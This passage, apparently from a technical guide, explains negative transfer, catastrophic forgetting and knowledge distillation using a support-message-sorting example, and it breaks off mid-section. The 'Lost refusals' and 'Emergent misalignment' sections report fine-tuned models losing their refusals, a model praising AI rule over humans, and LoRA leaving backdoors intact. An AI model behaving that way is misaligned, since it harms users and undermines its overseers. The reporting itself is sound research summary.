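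When the researchers tuned the same copies to answer questions about images, however, scores on that task kept improving with more pre-training, and only older abilities suffered. The next section covers losses of that kind.

Their explanation is progressive sensitivity, meaning that the same change to the weights does more damage the longer the model has been pre-trained. They pre-trained small models, with 15 to 90 million weights, on 4 to 128 billion tokens and then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The noise worsened the models' predictions of ordinary web text more after longer pre-training. At first, the model improves faster than its sensitivity grows, so longer pre-training still gives a better model after the noise is added. Later, the sensitivity grows faster, and longer pre-training gives a worse model after the noise. This reversal comes earlier when the noise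 is larger or, in fine-tuning, when the learning rate is higher.

A simplified linear network shows why there is a turning point. It learns the features of its task one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength $\sigma$ lowers the loss by $\sigma^2$, but it also lets noise disturb the network in another direction, which raises the loss by at least $c\sigma$, where $c$ grows with the size of the noise. If $c$ is 0.5, a feature of strength 2 lowers the loss by 4 and raises it by about 1, while a feature of strength 0.2 lowers it by 0.04 and raises it by 0.1. Late in pre-training, the network learns mostly these weak features, which improve it only if it is not changed afterwards.

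Springer and colleagues did not see the effect in a model with 7 billion weights pre-trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. Larger models may still be susceptible, because OLMo-1B began to show the effect after about 2,500 tokens per weight, and the larger model was trained on only about 430. If the effect depends on tokens per weight, the larger model would have needed over 17 trillion tokens to show it. Llama 3 8B, which Meta pre-trained on 15 trillion tokens, comes fairly close to that threshold, at about 1,900 per weight.

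### Tokens or learning rate?

Later researchers have confirmed the effect in small models but questioned its cause. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pre-training, so the later copies of OLMo-1B had trained at a lower rate as well as on more tokens.

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, think the lower rate is mainly to blame. Their argument concerns sharpness, or how steeply the loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. For small changes, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, put the damage at roughly

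$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times \text{distance}^2 \times \text{curvature}$$

so fine-tuning that moves the weights equally far does twice the damage where the loss curves twice as sharply. A high learning rate keeps a model out of sharply curved regions, because its steps are too large to settle there. When developers lower the rate, the model can settle in them.

SmolLM3, which has 3 billion weights, is a useful test because its developers kept the learning rate constant for most of pre-training and lowered it only at the end. While the rate was constant, the model's sharpness stayed flat even as it trained on more tokens. When the rate fell, sharpness rose steeply, and the damage from fine-tuning jumped at the same point. Sharpness followed the same pattern in Apertus, which has 8 billion weights. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational.

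The number of tokens probably matters as well. In Springer and colleagues' small models, the learning rate always fell to zero by the end of training, yet the models trained on more tokens were more sensitive. Watts and colleagues found the same growing sensitivity in a model with 60 million weights, although three of those researchers had also worked on the original study.

Developers could avoid some of the harm by not lowering the learning rate during pre-training. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) kept the rate constant while pre-training models with 1 and 8 billion weights, and compared them with models trained on the best of several schedules that lowered it. The constant-rate models scored 1.7 and 0.8 points lower before fine-tuning, but 0.3 and 1.1 points higher afterwards. *Weight Decay Improves Language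 Model Plasticity* (2026) reports a similar benefit from stronger weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during pre-training. It also finds that a model's score before fine-tuning does not fully predict its score afterwards.

The company can choose between pre-trained models by their scores after fine-tuning. It can also use the lowest learning rate that still performs well on the new task, as Rofin and colleagues recommend. Patil and colleagues reduced the damage in the OLMo-1B copies by starting fine-tuning on the old pre-training data and gradually shifting to the new data. This requires some of the original data, which few developers publish.

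### Baselines that catch negative transfer

The most reliable way to find negative transfer is to train a model without pre-training and compare its performance with the pre-trained model's. The company could train a small network from random weights, or a classifier that only counts words, on its 1,300 messages in a few minutes. This comparison does not strictly measure Wang and colleagues' gap, because the models differ in method as well as starting weights. But if the word-counting classifier sorts messages better than the tuned language model, the company should use the classifier, whatever the reason.

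Frozen features make a good second baseline. If full fine-tuning scores below them, the likely cause is feature distortion, and training the output layer first may help. If the frozen features themselves score below the word counter, the pre-trained model may not suit the task.

Small differences in error rate are hard to confirm. Suppose a reused model gets 60 of 500 test messages wrong (12%) and a model trained from scratch gets 50 wrong (10%). If both fail on the same 20 messages, the reused model makes 40 mistakes that the other avoids, and the other makes 30 that the reused model avoids. Two equally good models could easily differ by about eight on those counts by chance, so a difference of ten is only weak evidence that the reused model is worse.

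### Transferability scores

Someone choosing among hundreds of pre-trained models can't fine-tune them all. *Benchmarking Transferability* (2025) explains that researchers developed transferability scores to address this problem. Each score uses a calculation that takes little compute to estimate how well a model would do after fine-tuning.

LEEP, one of the earliest, uses the old model's answers to its old question. Suppose a model sorts messages into complaints and questions, and the company tries it on two billing messages and two login messages. It gives each billing message a 90% probability of being a complaint, and each login message 20%. *Topology-Driven Transferability Estimation for 3D Medical Vision Foundation Models* (2026) sets out the calculation in three steps. The first averages the probabilities to find how often the old and new labels go together: "billing" and "complaint"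 get 0.45, "login" and "complaint" 0.10. The second turns these into a translation from old labels to new ones, so that a complaint is a billing message with probability 0.45/0.55, or 82%. The same sum for questions gives 11%. The third uses the translation to predict the new labels and takes the average log of the probability given to the correct one:

$$\text{LEEP} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\Big(\sum_z \hat P(y_i \mid z)\,\theta(x_i)_z\Big)$$

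Here $\theta(x_i)_z$ is the old model's probability for old label $z$ on message $i$, and $\hat P(y_i \mid z)$ is the translation. Each billing message gets a probability of 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.11 × 0.1, or about 0.75, and by symmetry so does each login message. The score is log 0.75, or about −0.29. Scores nearer zero are better, and a model that gave each label 50% every time would score −0.69.

LEEP only works on models with a classification output layer. *Robustness of transferability estimation metrics for medical imaging* (2026) describes a variant, NLEEP, that removes this requirement by grouping the features into clusters and using the clusters in place of the old labels.

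LogME needs only the features and the new labels. It computes how probable the labels are under a linear output layer, averaged over many possible settings of that layer's weights. Using only the best setting would make every candidate look excellent, because with 4,096 features and 1,300 messages an output layer can usually fit even random labels perfectly. *Model Recycling Framework for Multi-Source Data-Free Supervised Transfer Learning* (2025) rates LogME as more accurate than LEEP but too slow for very large collections of models.

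The scores vary widely in accuracy. *Analysis of Transferability Estimation Metrics for Surgical Phase Recognition* (2025) tested three of them on surgical videos using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when a score ranks the models in the right order and −1 when it reverses them. LogME reached about 0.83 on both datasets, meaning it ordered roughly 92% of model pairs correctly. TransRate, a newer score, got −0.19, which is worse than a random ranking would average.

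*On dataset transferability in medical image classification* (2024) found less encouraging results on 11 medical datasets. The transferability scores LEEP and NLEEP beat some of their more elaborate successors, but when the task was to rank different networks pre-trained on ImageNet, no score correlated positively with the true results on every dataset. *How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric* (2025) notes that researchers tested LogME and five other scores on the same 11 convolutional networks and six image datasets. Good results on that benchmark are little evidence that the scores work for language models.

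A good transferability score also can't rule out negative transfer. It only ranks the candidate models against each other, and the best of them may still perform worse than a model trained from scratch. For a company with two or three candidates, the scores save almost no work, because LogME needs the same features as the frozen-feature baseline, which measures accuracy directly.

### Choosing and filtering the source

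When the source data is available, engineers can remove the harmful part. Wang and colleagues trained a second network to estimate the probability $D$ that a pair of photo and label came from the target rather than the source. Each source example gets weight $D/(1-D)$ in training, so one with $D = 0.5$ counts fully and one with $D = 0.1$ counts for a ninth. In the worst case in the table above, this raised accuracy from 51.3% to 80.6% and brought the gap from +28.4 points to −0.9. It made almost no difference with unspoiled sources that already resembled the target.

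Someone who has only the weights of pre-trained models can't filter the training examples, but may be able to combine several models. Boharon and Dar (2026) studied this for linear models in *Transfer Learning of Linear Regression with Multiple Pretrained Models*. A source model with more weights than training examples learns weights that are too small on average. With 250 examples and 1,000 weights, they average about a quarter of their true size. Combining several such models averages out their random errors but not this shrinkage. Correcting for the shrinkage made additional models much more useful. The same correction can't be expected to work on a language model, whose weights have a more complicated relationship to its answers.

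If the company finds a public collection of support messages to add to its own, the labels are the first thing to check. Two clerks could re-sort a hundred of the messages in an afternoon. If their answers often differ from the published labels, the collection follows different rules, and Wang and colleagues' experiments suggest that adding it could do more harm than good.

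## What fine-tuning makes a model forget

Suppose the company fine-tunes its reply-drafting assistant to sort messages as well. The sorting improves, but the drafts become curt, and some promise refunds the company doesn't give. This loss of earlier abilities is called catastrophic forgetting. Researchers have known about it in small networks since the 1980s.

### Why new training overwrites old abilities

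A network with two weights can show how fine-tuning causes forgetting. Its output is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and both weights start at 1. In the old task the input is (1, 1) and the right answer is 2, which the network gives. In the new task the input is (1, 0) and the right answer is 3. Training on the new task raises $w_1$ to 3 and leaves $w_2$ unchanged, because $x_2$ is 0. The network now gets the new task right, but its output for the old input is 4. Weights of 3 and −1 would have solved both tasks, but training does not find them because the new loss contains no old examples.

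*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) considers a model whose outputs are a mixture of an old kind and a new kind. It proves that if all the training examples are new, the training loss is lowest when the model produces no old outputs. Real training usually stops long before that point, and a real model's outputs also depend on the prompt, so the theorem shows that training on only new examples pushes a model towards forgetting, but not how much it will forget.

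A language model's output layer has a row of weights for each token. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, found that forgetting was concentrated in the rows for tokens that rarely occur in the new text. This is probably because of the slope $p_k - q_k$. For an absent token, the target $q_k$ is always 0, so the slope is always positive and every training step pushes the token's score down. A one-line change to the training algorithm removed 39.4% to 67.9% of the forgetting in the seven settings where training was stable, without harming performance on the new task.

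### Do tasks that share components interfere more?

If forgetting comes from shared weights, tasks that share more of the network should damage each other more. Li, Sen and colleagues tested this in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (September 2026), using four models with 124 million to 7 billion weights. The tasks were sentiment classification, question answering and translation. For each task, they estimated how much each connection in the tuned model mattered by corrupting the input and measuring the effect on the answer. They then compared the 400 most important connections across tasks.

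They report that a larger overlap went with a larger loss on the other task in all four models. However, across the 24 task pairs they list for the largest model, Llama 2 7B, the correlation between overlap and loss is about −0.3. In that model, tuning on question answering lowered one translation score by 88%, although the two tasks shared only 3.5% of their top connections.

Li and colleagues got more direct evidence from two of the smaller models by freezing the components that both tasks used and training the rest on the new task. Scores on the other task were 2.05% to 84.34% higher than after ordinary fine-tuning. They did not compare this with freezing the same number of random components, which might also have helped, and they did not report how freezing affected scores on the new task.

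### Distance from the original model

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that a model's outputs on the new task are enough to predict forgetting. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-weight Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can.

For each task, the researchers trained dozens of versions of the model using two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to copy answers from elsewhere. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, a checker marks them right or wrong, and training makes the right ones more probable. At similar scores on the new task, the versions trained by reinforcement learning kept nearly all their earlier abilities, while the supervised ones lost a lot, especially after training on mathematics.

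Shenfeld and colleagues explain the difference by how far each method moves the model's probabilities. They measure this with the KL divergence between the original model $\pi_0$ and the tuned model $\pi$, averaged over inputs from the new task:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi) = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\log\frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

Suppose a reply can open in two good ways and one bad way, and the original model gives them probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20%. Reinforcement learning might cut the bad opening to 1% and scale up the good ones in proportion, to about 74% and 25%, giving a divergence of 0.43. If the supervised examples all happen to use the second good opening, training on them might produce 1%, 98% and 1%, with a divergence of 2.74. Both tuned models open well 99% of the time, but the second has moved much further from the original. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows mathematically,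 for a simple classifier, that fitting arbitrary preferences like this one can cause forgetting even when every training answer is correct.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested the idea on an image network small enough to train many times. They pre-trained it on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then fine-tuned it only to classify digits as odd or even. KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, while the total change in the weights explained only 34%. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

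Supervised training can do well on this measure if its labels are well chosen. The researchers calculated which fully correct labels were closest to the original network's outputs, and a network trained on those labels forgot even less than one trained with reinforcement learning. Training the language model only on its own correct answers worked about as well as full reinforcement learning, while training it on other models' right and wrong answers worked no better than ordinary supervised training. Training on a model's own current outputs, called on-policy training, keeps the divergence small because those outputs are already fairly probable.

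### How fresh must the model's own answers be?

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) found the same advantage for reinforcement learning. These are its results for Llama 3.1 8B, in percentage points. A negative drop means other abilities improved slightly.

| New task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: drop elsewhere | Reinforcement: gain | Reinforcement: drop elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
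| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

Generating new answers at every training step takes a lot of compute, so Chen and colleagues tried doing it less often. When the model wrote all the answers once, before training, it still forgot a lot. When it wrote a new set at the start of each epoch and trained on the correct ones, it did as well on the new task as with ordinary supervised training and forgot little or nothing. The company could do this for sorting, because it can check each answer against the clerk's label, but it has no such check for drafted replies.

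Chen and colleagues found a weaker link between forgetting and KL divergence, with a correlation of 0.52. In a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, reinforcement learning on arithmetic puzzles produced a divergence of 34.9 but a drop of only 0.9 points. Supervised training on general knowledge produced a divergence of 3.0 and a drop of 14.0 points. KL divergence may therefore be useful for comparing ways of training on one task, but a low value does not guarantee that the model has kept its abilities.

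Reinforcement learning can also cause forgetting. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026), a model being trained on mathematics got worse at some of its own training problems while improving on others.

### How much is due to the learning rate

Joshi, Srebro and Malach argued in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (November 2026) that much of the forgetting in these comparisons came from badly chosen settings. They repeated the general-knowledge experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, where Chen and colleagues had measured the drop of 38.5 points. With a lower learning rate and smaller batches, supervised training matched reinforcement learning on the new task and caused essentially no forgetting. When a Qwen model was trained on tool use, gentler settings lowered its score on that task by 1.03 points but preserved 9.27 points elsewhere.

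Engineers can easily miss such settings because they normally choose the ones that score best on the new task. On chemistry questions, that choice gained 2.2 points but lost a further 7.1 points on other tasks.

A lower learning rate did not always solve the problem, however. On questions from the US bar exam, supervised training gained 23.3 points at its best compromise but lost 9.9 elsewhere. Joshi and colleagues compared it with an on-policy method, in which the model is given the correct answer and then used as the teacher for its own attempts. This method gained 26.7 points and lost 5.4. With losses limited to 3 points, supervised training gained 7.3 points and the on-policy method gained 18.5.

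These results undermine the claim that training must be on-policy to avoid forgetting. They are compatible with the KL account, since smaller updates probably also keep the model's outputs closer to the original model's. Joshi and colleagues looked for warning signs during training, but neither the new-task loss nor the size of the weight changes separated the harmful runs from the harmless ones. They do not report trying KL divergence.

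### Does LoRA forget less?

In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) tuned Llama 2 7B on programming and mathematics, then tested its common sense and science knowledge. After training on programming instructions, the model's average score on those tests was 0.509 with LoRA at rank 64 and 0.414 with full fine-tuning. However, it also learned less programming with LoRA at that rank. With LoRA at rank 256, it learned as much programming as with full fine-tuning and still forgot less. Mathematics training caused about the same amount of forgetting with both methods.

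Later studies disagree about how general this advantage is. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that LoRA forgot less even when both methods fitted the new data equally well, though not in every case. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compared LoRA with five similar methods, and LoRA forgot least in 9 of 12 settings. In *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026), BERT, an older language model, learned several tasks in a row and forgot 19.9% with full fine-tuning and 0.6% with LoRA, but its final average accuracy was lower with LoRA (59.5% against 64.5%). In *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026), however, a model taught new medical facts lost 50.4% of its previously correct answers with LoRA and 46.5% with full fine-tuning, though it learned about the same amount with each method.

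The learning rate explains much of this disagreement. For each method, Biderman and colleagues used the rate that worked best on the new task. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, reproduced LoRA's advantage when they chose rates the same way, but it disappeared when they also tried lower rates. For every LoRA version of GPT-2, they then found a fully fine-tuned version that had learned at least as much and forgotten less, provided they used the same training algorithm as in pre-training. They found the same for Llama 2 7B on mathematics.

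LoRA therefore helps protect old abilities when a company tunes only for the new task, but a company that also tests those abilities may do as well with full fine-tuning. Because LoRA tends to preserve old behaviour, it also often leaves backdoors in place (*Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, 2026).

### Lost refusals

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken this training. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers. The model's rate of harmful responses rose from 0.3% to 16.1%.

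Newer models have the same weakness. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight chat models of 8 to 32 billion weights on only harmless data, producing 138 versions. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B originally complied with 0.7% of harmful requests. After fine-tuning on general instructions, it complied with 34% to 59% when tuned with LoRA and 53% to 84% when all its weights were tuned.

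Fine-tuning on narrower data, such as school mathematics or medical exam questions, usually left refusals intact in these experiments. That is mildly reassuring for a message sorter, but *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA training on the same mathematics problems substantially reduced refusals. For real medical models, *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that medical fine-tuning made one family of models safer and three less safe.

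Refusals can also disappear faster than other abilities. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), full fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples raised a Llama 3 model's compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 85.7%. More extensive safety training beforehand limited the rise to 59.6%. Two other recently learned skills declined much less.

Cao and colleagues also tested whether the tuned models had lost the distinction between harmful and harmless requests. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the network's internal signals, on each original model and applied it unchanged to the tuned versions. In all 138 versions, the probe still separated the two kinds of request almost perfectly when it read the signals at the end of the user's request. The separation shrank only at the point just before the answer began, and it shrank more in models whose refusals had weakened more. The tuned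 models therefore still held the information that a request was harmful, but it no longer reliably led to a refusal.

Joshi and colleagues found that after fine-tuning, scores fell mostly on tests where the model had to write something, such as code or a mathematical solution, and much less on multiple-choice tests. A company that checks only multiple-choice scores could miss most of the damage.

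### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant gave code with security flaws and did not mention them. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the tuned model gave misaligned answers, such as praise for AI ruling over humans, about 20% of the time. The original model gave none. This differs from lost refusals, because the tuned model still refused many harmful requests.

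Training on the same flawed code did not cause this change when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The implied intention behind the answers therefore seems to matter.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers at OpenAI found patterns of internal activity associated with morally dubious characters. Strengthening one of these patterns made the model's answers misaligned. Their explanation is that training on flawed code made the model more likely to act like such a character in general, rather than only teaching it to write flawed code. Training it on a few hundred harmless examples restored normal behaviour, which suggests that the flawed code had not erased what the model learned earlier.

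### What the remedies cost

Replay mixes old examples into the new training data. In the two-weight network, adding the old example would lead training to the weights 3 and −1, which solve both tasks. For most language models the original data is not public, but Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, showed that text generated by the model itself can replace it. They let the original model write freely, without a prompt, and penalised the tuned model for changing its predictions on that text:

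$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$$

Here the divergence is measured on the replayed text, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Training with this penalty almost eliminated forgetting when a Llama model with one billion weights was taught to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Ordinary training on replacement text from another developer made forgetting worse, probably because the model had to learn that text as well.

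This penalty requires extra computation at every step, and it can preserve the old task without harming the new one only if the model has spare capacity. If the two-weight network had only $w_1$, the old task would need it to be 2 and the new task would need it to be 3, so no value would solve both. Marek and colleagues saw this conflict in a model with 6 million weights that they had pre-trained on 17,000 tokens per weight. The model could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English. The progressive sensitivity described earlier may also contribute to such losses.

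Penalising changes to the weights involves a similar trade-off. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) added such a penalty to LoRA, which preserved about 4 points of earlier performance, but stronger penalties made the model learn less or take longer to learn. *MSSR* (2026) points out that these methods need reliable estimates of which of a model's billions of weights matter, and favours replay as more practical.

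Smaller updates need no old data, but they make training slower. Marek and colleagues found that, at low learning rates, halving the rate roughly doubles the number of steps needed to reach the same loss. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) proposes lowering the rate only when the loss is high, and reports less forgetting with no drop in accuracy on the new task.

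Averaging the old and new weights takes even less computation, because it happens after training. In the two-weight network, the average of the old and new $w_1$ is 2. The old answer is then 3 instead of 2, and the new answer is 2 instead of 3, so averaging halves the forgetting and gives up half the gain. Averaging can work better in large networks. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) averaged the original and tuned weights of CLIP and improved its accuracy on both familiar and shifted images.

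Several researchers have applied these ideas to refusals. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats the loss of refusals as a form of forgetting and adapts existing remedies for forgetting. The method in *RefusalGuard* protects the internal signals associated with refusal. It kept the model much safer than plain LoRA did, with a competitive score in mathematics.

The company can avoid the trade-off by storing its LoRA update separately and switching it on to sort messages and off to draft replies. The drafts would then come from the original model. If the company needs one model that does both, it should test refusals as well as drafts before and after fine-tuning. It should repeat these tests for every new version, because Cao and colleagues found that changing only the random seed could alter compliance with harmful requests by up to 26 points.

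## How a student model learns from a teacher's outputs

Suppose the company's tuned sorter has 8 billion weights and costs too much to run on every incoming message. A network with 100 million weights would need roughly an eightieth of the computation. The company could train this small network on its 1,300 labelled messages alone, or use the large one as a teacher. Most distillation still follows the method Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) described in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*.

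### The distillation loss

To keep the numbers short, take only three kinds of message: billing, login trouble and delivery. For one message the teacher computes logits of 4, 2 and 0, which softmax turns into probabilities of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The two small probabilities have little effect on the loss, so a student that matches these targets learns mainly that the answer is "billing". Hinton and colleagues therefore divide the logits by a temperature $T$, as engineers do to correct overconfidence:

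$$q_k(T) = \frac{e^{v_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{v_j/T}}$$

Here $v_k$ is the teacher's logit for kind $k$. A temperature of 1 gives ordinary softmax. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 4 gives 1, 0.5 and 0, and the probabilities become 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. The order is the same, but all three now contribute noticeably to the loss.

The student's own logits $z_k$ go through the same formula and give $p_k(T)$. If the message also has a true label $y$, the full loss is

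$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(y,\ p(1)\big) + \alpha\,T^2\,\mathrm{CE}\big(q(T),\ p(T)\big)$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much the teacher counts. For the 200,000 unlabelled messages, only the second term applies. After training, the student runs at a temperature of 1.

Hinton and colleagues usually got the best results when they gave the true labels much less weight than the teacher's outputs. Including the labels still helped, because a small student can't match its teacher exactly, and it does better if its errors lean towards the right answer.

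### Why the loss contains the temperature squared

The slope of the second cross-entropy with respect to each of the student's logits is

$$\frac{p_k(T) - q_k(T)}{T}$$

This is the usual gap between probability and target, divided by $T$ because softmax receives $z_k/T$ instead of $z_k$. The gap itself also shrinks as the temperature rises, since both sets of probabilities become more even. For high temperatures, $e^x$ is close to $1 + x$. If the logits of each network average zero and there are $N$ kinds, the slope is then about

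$$\frac{z_k - v_k}{N\,T^2}$$

Multiplying by $T^2$ cancels the shrinkage. The table shows the slopes for a student at the start of training, when it assigns each of the three kinds a probability of one third.

| Target | Billing | Login trouble | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| True label | −0.67 | +0.33 | +0.33 |
| Teacher, $T = 1$ | −0.53 | +0.22 | +0.32 |
| Teacher, $T = 4$, without the factor | −0.043 | +0.007 | +0.037 |
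| Teacher, $T = 4$, times 16 | −0.69 | +0.10 | +0.59 |
| Teacher, $T = 8$, without the factor | −0.011 | +0.001 | +0.010 |
| Teacher, $T = 8$, times 64 | −0.69 | +0.05 | +0.63 |

Without the factor, doubling the temperature from 4 to 8 would cut the teacher's influence to about a quarter, and the true label would dominate training. The factor lets an engineer try several temperatures without resetting $\alpha$ each time. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) describes this weighting as still conventional.

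At a very high temperature, the slope is approximately proportional to $z_k - v_k$, so the student learns to copy the teacher's logits, including the very negative ones. Those may be mostly noise, because ordinary training hardly constrains them. In Hinton and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits, students with at least 300 units in each of their two hidden layers did about equally well at any temperature above 8. Students with 30 units per layer did best between 2.5 and 4, probably because they were too small to learn the noise as well as the useful logits. The company could try temperatures of 1, 2, 4 and 8 on its validation set.

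### What the wrong answers teach

Training on the true label lowers the scores for login trouble and delivery equally. Training on the teacher's probabilities at a temperature of 4 lowers the delivery score almost six times as much as the login trouble score, so the student learns that this billing message has something in common with login messages. Hinton and colleagues give the example of a good network that might very occasionally mistake a photograph of a BMW for a garbage truck, but far less often for a carrot.

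On the digits, the large network made 67 test errors. A smaller one made 146 when it trained only on the labels, and 74 when it also matched the large network's outputs at a temperature of 20. The large network had trained on digits shifted by up to two pixels, while the small one had seen none, so it must have learned some tolerance for shifts from the large network's probabilities. The comparison favors matching the outputs, though, because the network with 146 errors had no regularization to keep it from fitting its training examples too closely. Some other form of regularization might also have helped.

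A second test is harder to explain that way. Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the student's training images, so the student could learn about 3s only from the small probabilities the teacher assigned to "3" on images of other digits. The student got 133 of the 1,010 test 3s wrong. Most of those errors occurred because the fixed offset in the student's score for "3" was much too low, since no training image had been a 3. After they raised that offset, the student recognised 98.6% of the 3s.

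This could help the company with fraud reports, since its training set has only about 13. The fraud probabilities that the teacher assigns to ordinary billing messages also give the student information about what fraud looks like. But the student may still predict fraud too rarely, so the company should check the student's offset for fraud on real fraud reports.

### Information, noise or regularization?

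Researchers disagree about why soft labels help. One explanation is that they contain information, often called dark knowledge, about which classes are similar. Another is that any softening of the targets regularizes the student, and the teacher's particular probabilities hardly matter. A third is that soft labels are less noisy than hard ones.

An experimenter can test the second explanation by replacing the teacher with a uniform distribution. If there are ten kinds of message, and the uniform distribution gets a tenth of the weight and the correct label gets the rest, the target for a billing message is 0.91 for billing and 0.01 for each other kind. This technique, called label smoothing, gives the student no information about which classes are similar. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) made this comparison in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in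 Neural Networks*, for which they trained over 4,000 models on images, audio and text. The uniform targets often produced the largest improvements, which supports the regularization explanation.

Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) came to the opposite conclusion in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*. They trained a teacher on all of CIFAR-100 and gave students of the same design only some of the photographs:

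| Share of the photographs | Accuracy with true labels | Change with label smoothing | Change with distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12.4% | +0.5 | +9.8 |
| 10% | 35.4% | +0.4 | +25.5 |
| 40% | 65.7% | +0.6 | +8.8 |
| 100% | 74.4% | +0.5 | +2.1 |

Smoothing cannot account for a gain of 25 points. When the researchers replaced the teacher's probabilities with its hard labels, the gains also shrank, especially for small shares of the data.

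The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In Lanzillotta and colleagues' experiment, the student trained on 10% of the photographs and the teacher on all of them, so the teacher had a lot to pass on. Mason-Williams and colleagues mostly gave the teacher and student the same data, which left little for the teacher to add. Their results still differ in the last row of the table, where distillation beat smoothing by 1.6 points. This may be because Mason-Williams and colleagues used a temperature of 1 in their main experiments, while Lanzillotta and colleagues tuned it for each dataset.

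In *What Do Students Learn?*, Kang and Kim (2026) examined the features that networks use, again on CIFAR-100. A small network used about 71 features per photograph when trained on labels and about 60 when trained with a teacher, which itself used about 59. The student had dropped many features that applied to only a few photographs, which is a form of regularization. It also shared more features with its teacher than the network trained on labels did, so the two explanations describe the same change in this case.

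Kang and Kim also found that the teacher's average probabilities for wrong classes had a correlation of 0.85 with the mistakes that ordinary networks made. Much of the information about which classes are similar therefore comes from the dataset, and a network can recover some of it from its own mistakes without a teacher.

The explanation from noise is that soft labels give the student a more consistent target than hard labels do. Suppose the clerks file 70% of messages like the double-charge complaint under billing and 30% under login trouble. With hard labels, most of these messages raise the billing score and the rest lower it. A soft label of 70% billing and 30% login trouble matches the average of the hard labels but gives the same target every time. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) traces this argument to Menon and colleagues, who published it in 2021.

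In *Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation*, Xie, Schmidt and Duchi (2026) study a family of simple models that includes logistic regression. They prove that training on labels and training on the teacher's outputs lead to the same final weights, but that the weights fluctuate less during training with the teacher. The advantage is at least as large as the noise in the labels and disappears if the labels have no noise. When they trained small GPT-2 models on web text, distillation reached a given loss in fewer steps than ordinary training, and saved the most steps on text where the next word was hard to predict.

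Xie and colleagues conclude that distillation makes training faster but does not produce a better model. They cite a supporting study of distillation at different scales, which found that, with enough data, a student with the best possible teacher did no better than the same model trained on true labels. However, their own theorems cover only students that have as much data as their teacher, not a student with a tenth of the photographs.

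Noise reduction is also hard to separate from similarity information, because the 30% for login trouble provides both. *Rethinking Soft Labels for Knowledge Distillation* (2021) found that the soft labels that reduced variance also grouped classes with similar meanings.

If soft labels work by reducing noise, the best teacher is the one whose probabilities are closest to the true ones. *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers* (2026) found that such teachers did produce steadier training and more accurate students. But a teacher can be accurate without estimating probabilities well, as *Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* (2024) points out. A teacher that always assigns 99.99% probability to the right answer is very accurate, but its soft labels are practically hard ones. This is one reason a more accurate teacher can produce a worse student.

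The company's teacher learned from a huge amount of text that won't be in the student's training data. The company's case is therefore much closer to the 10% row than to the 100% row, and the gain could be large.

### Matching tokens and copying responses

Because a language model chooses a token at every position in the text, distillation can treat each position as a separate classification. Write $x$ for the prompt and $y_{<t}$ for the part of the response before position $t$. The loss at that position is

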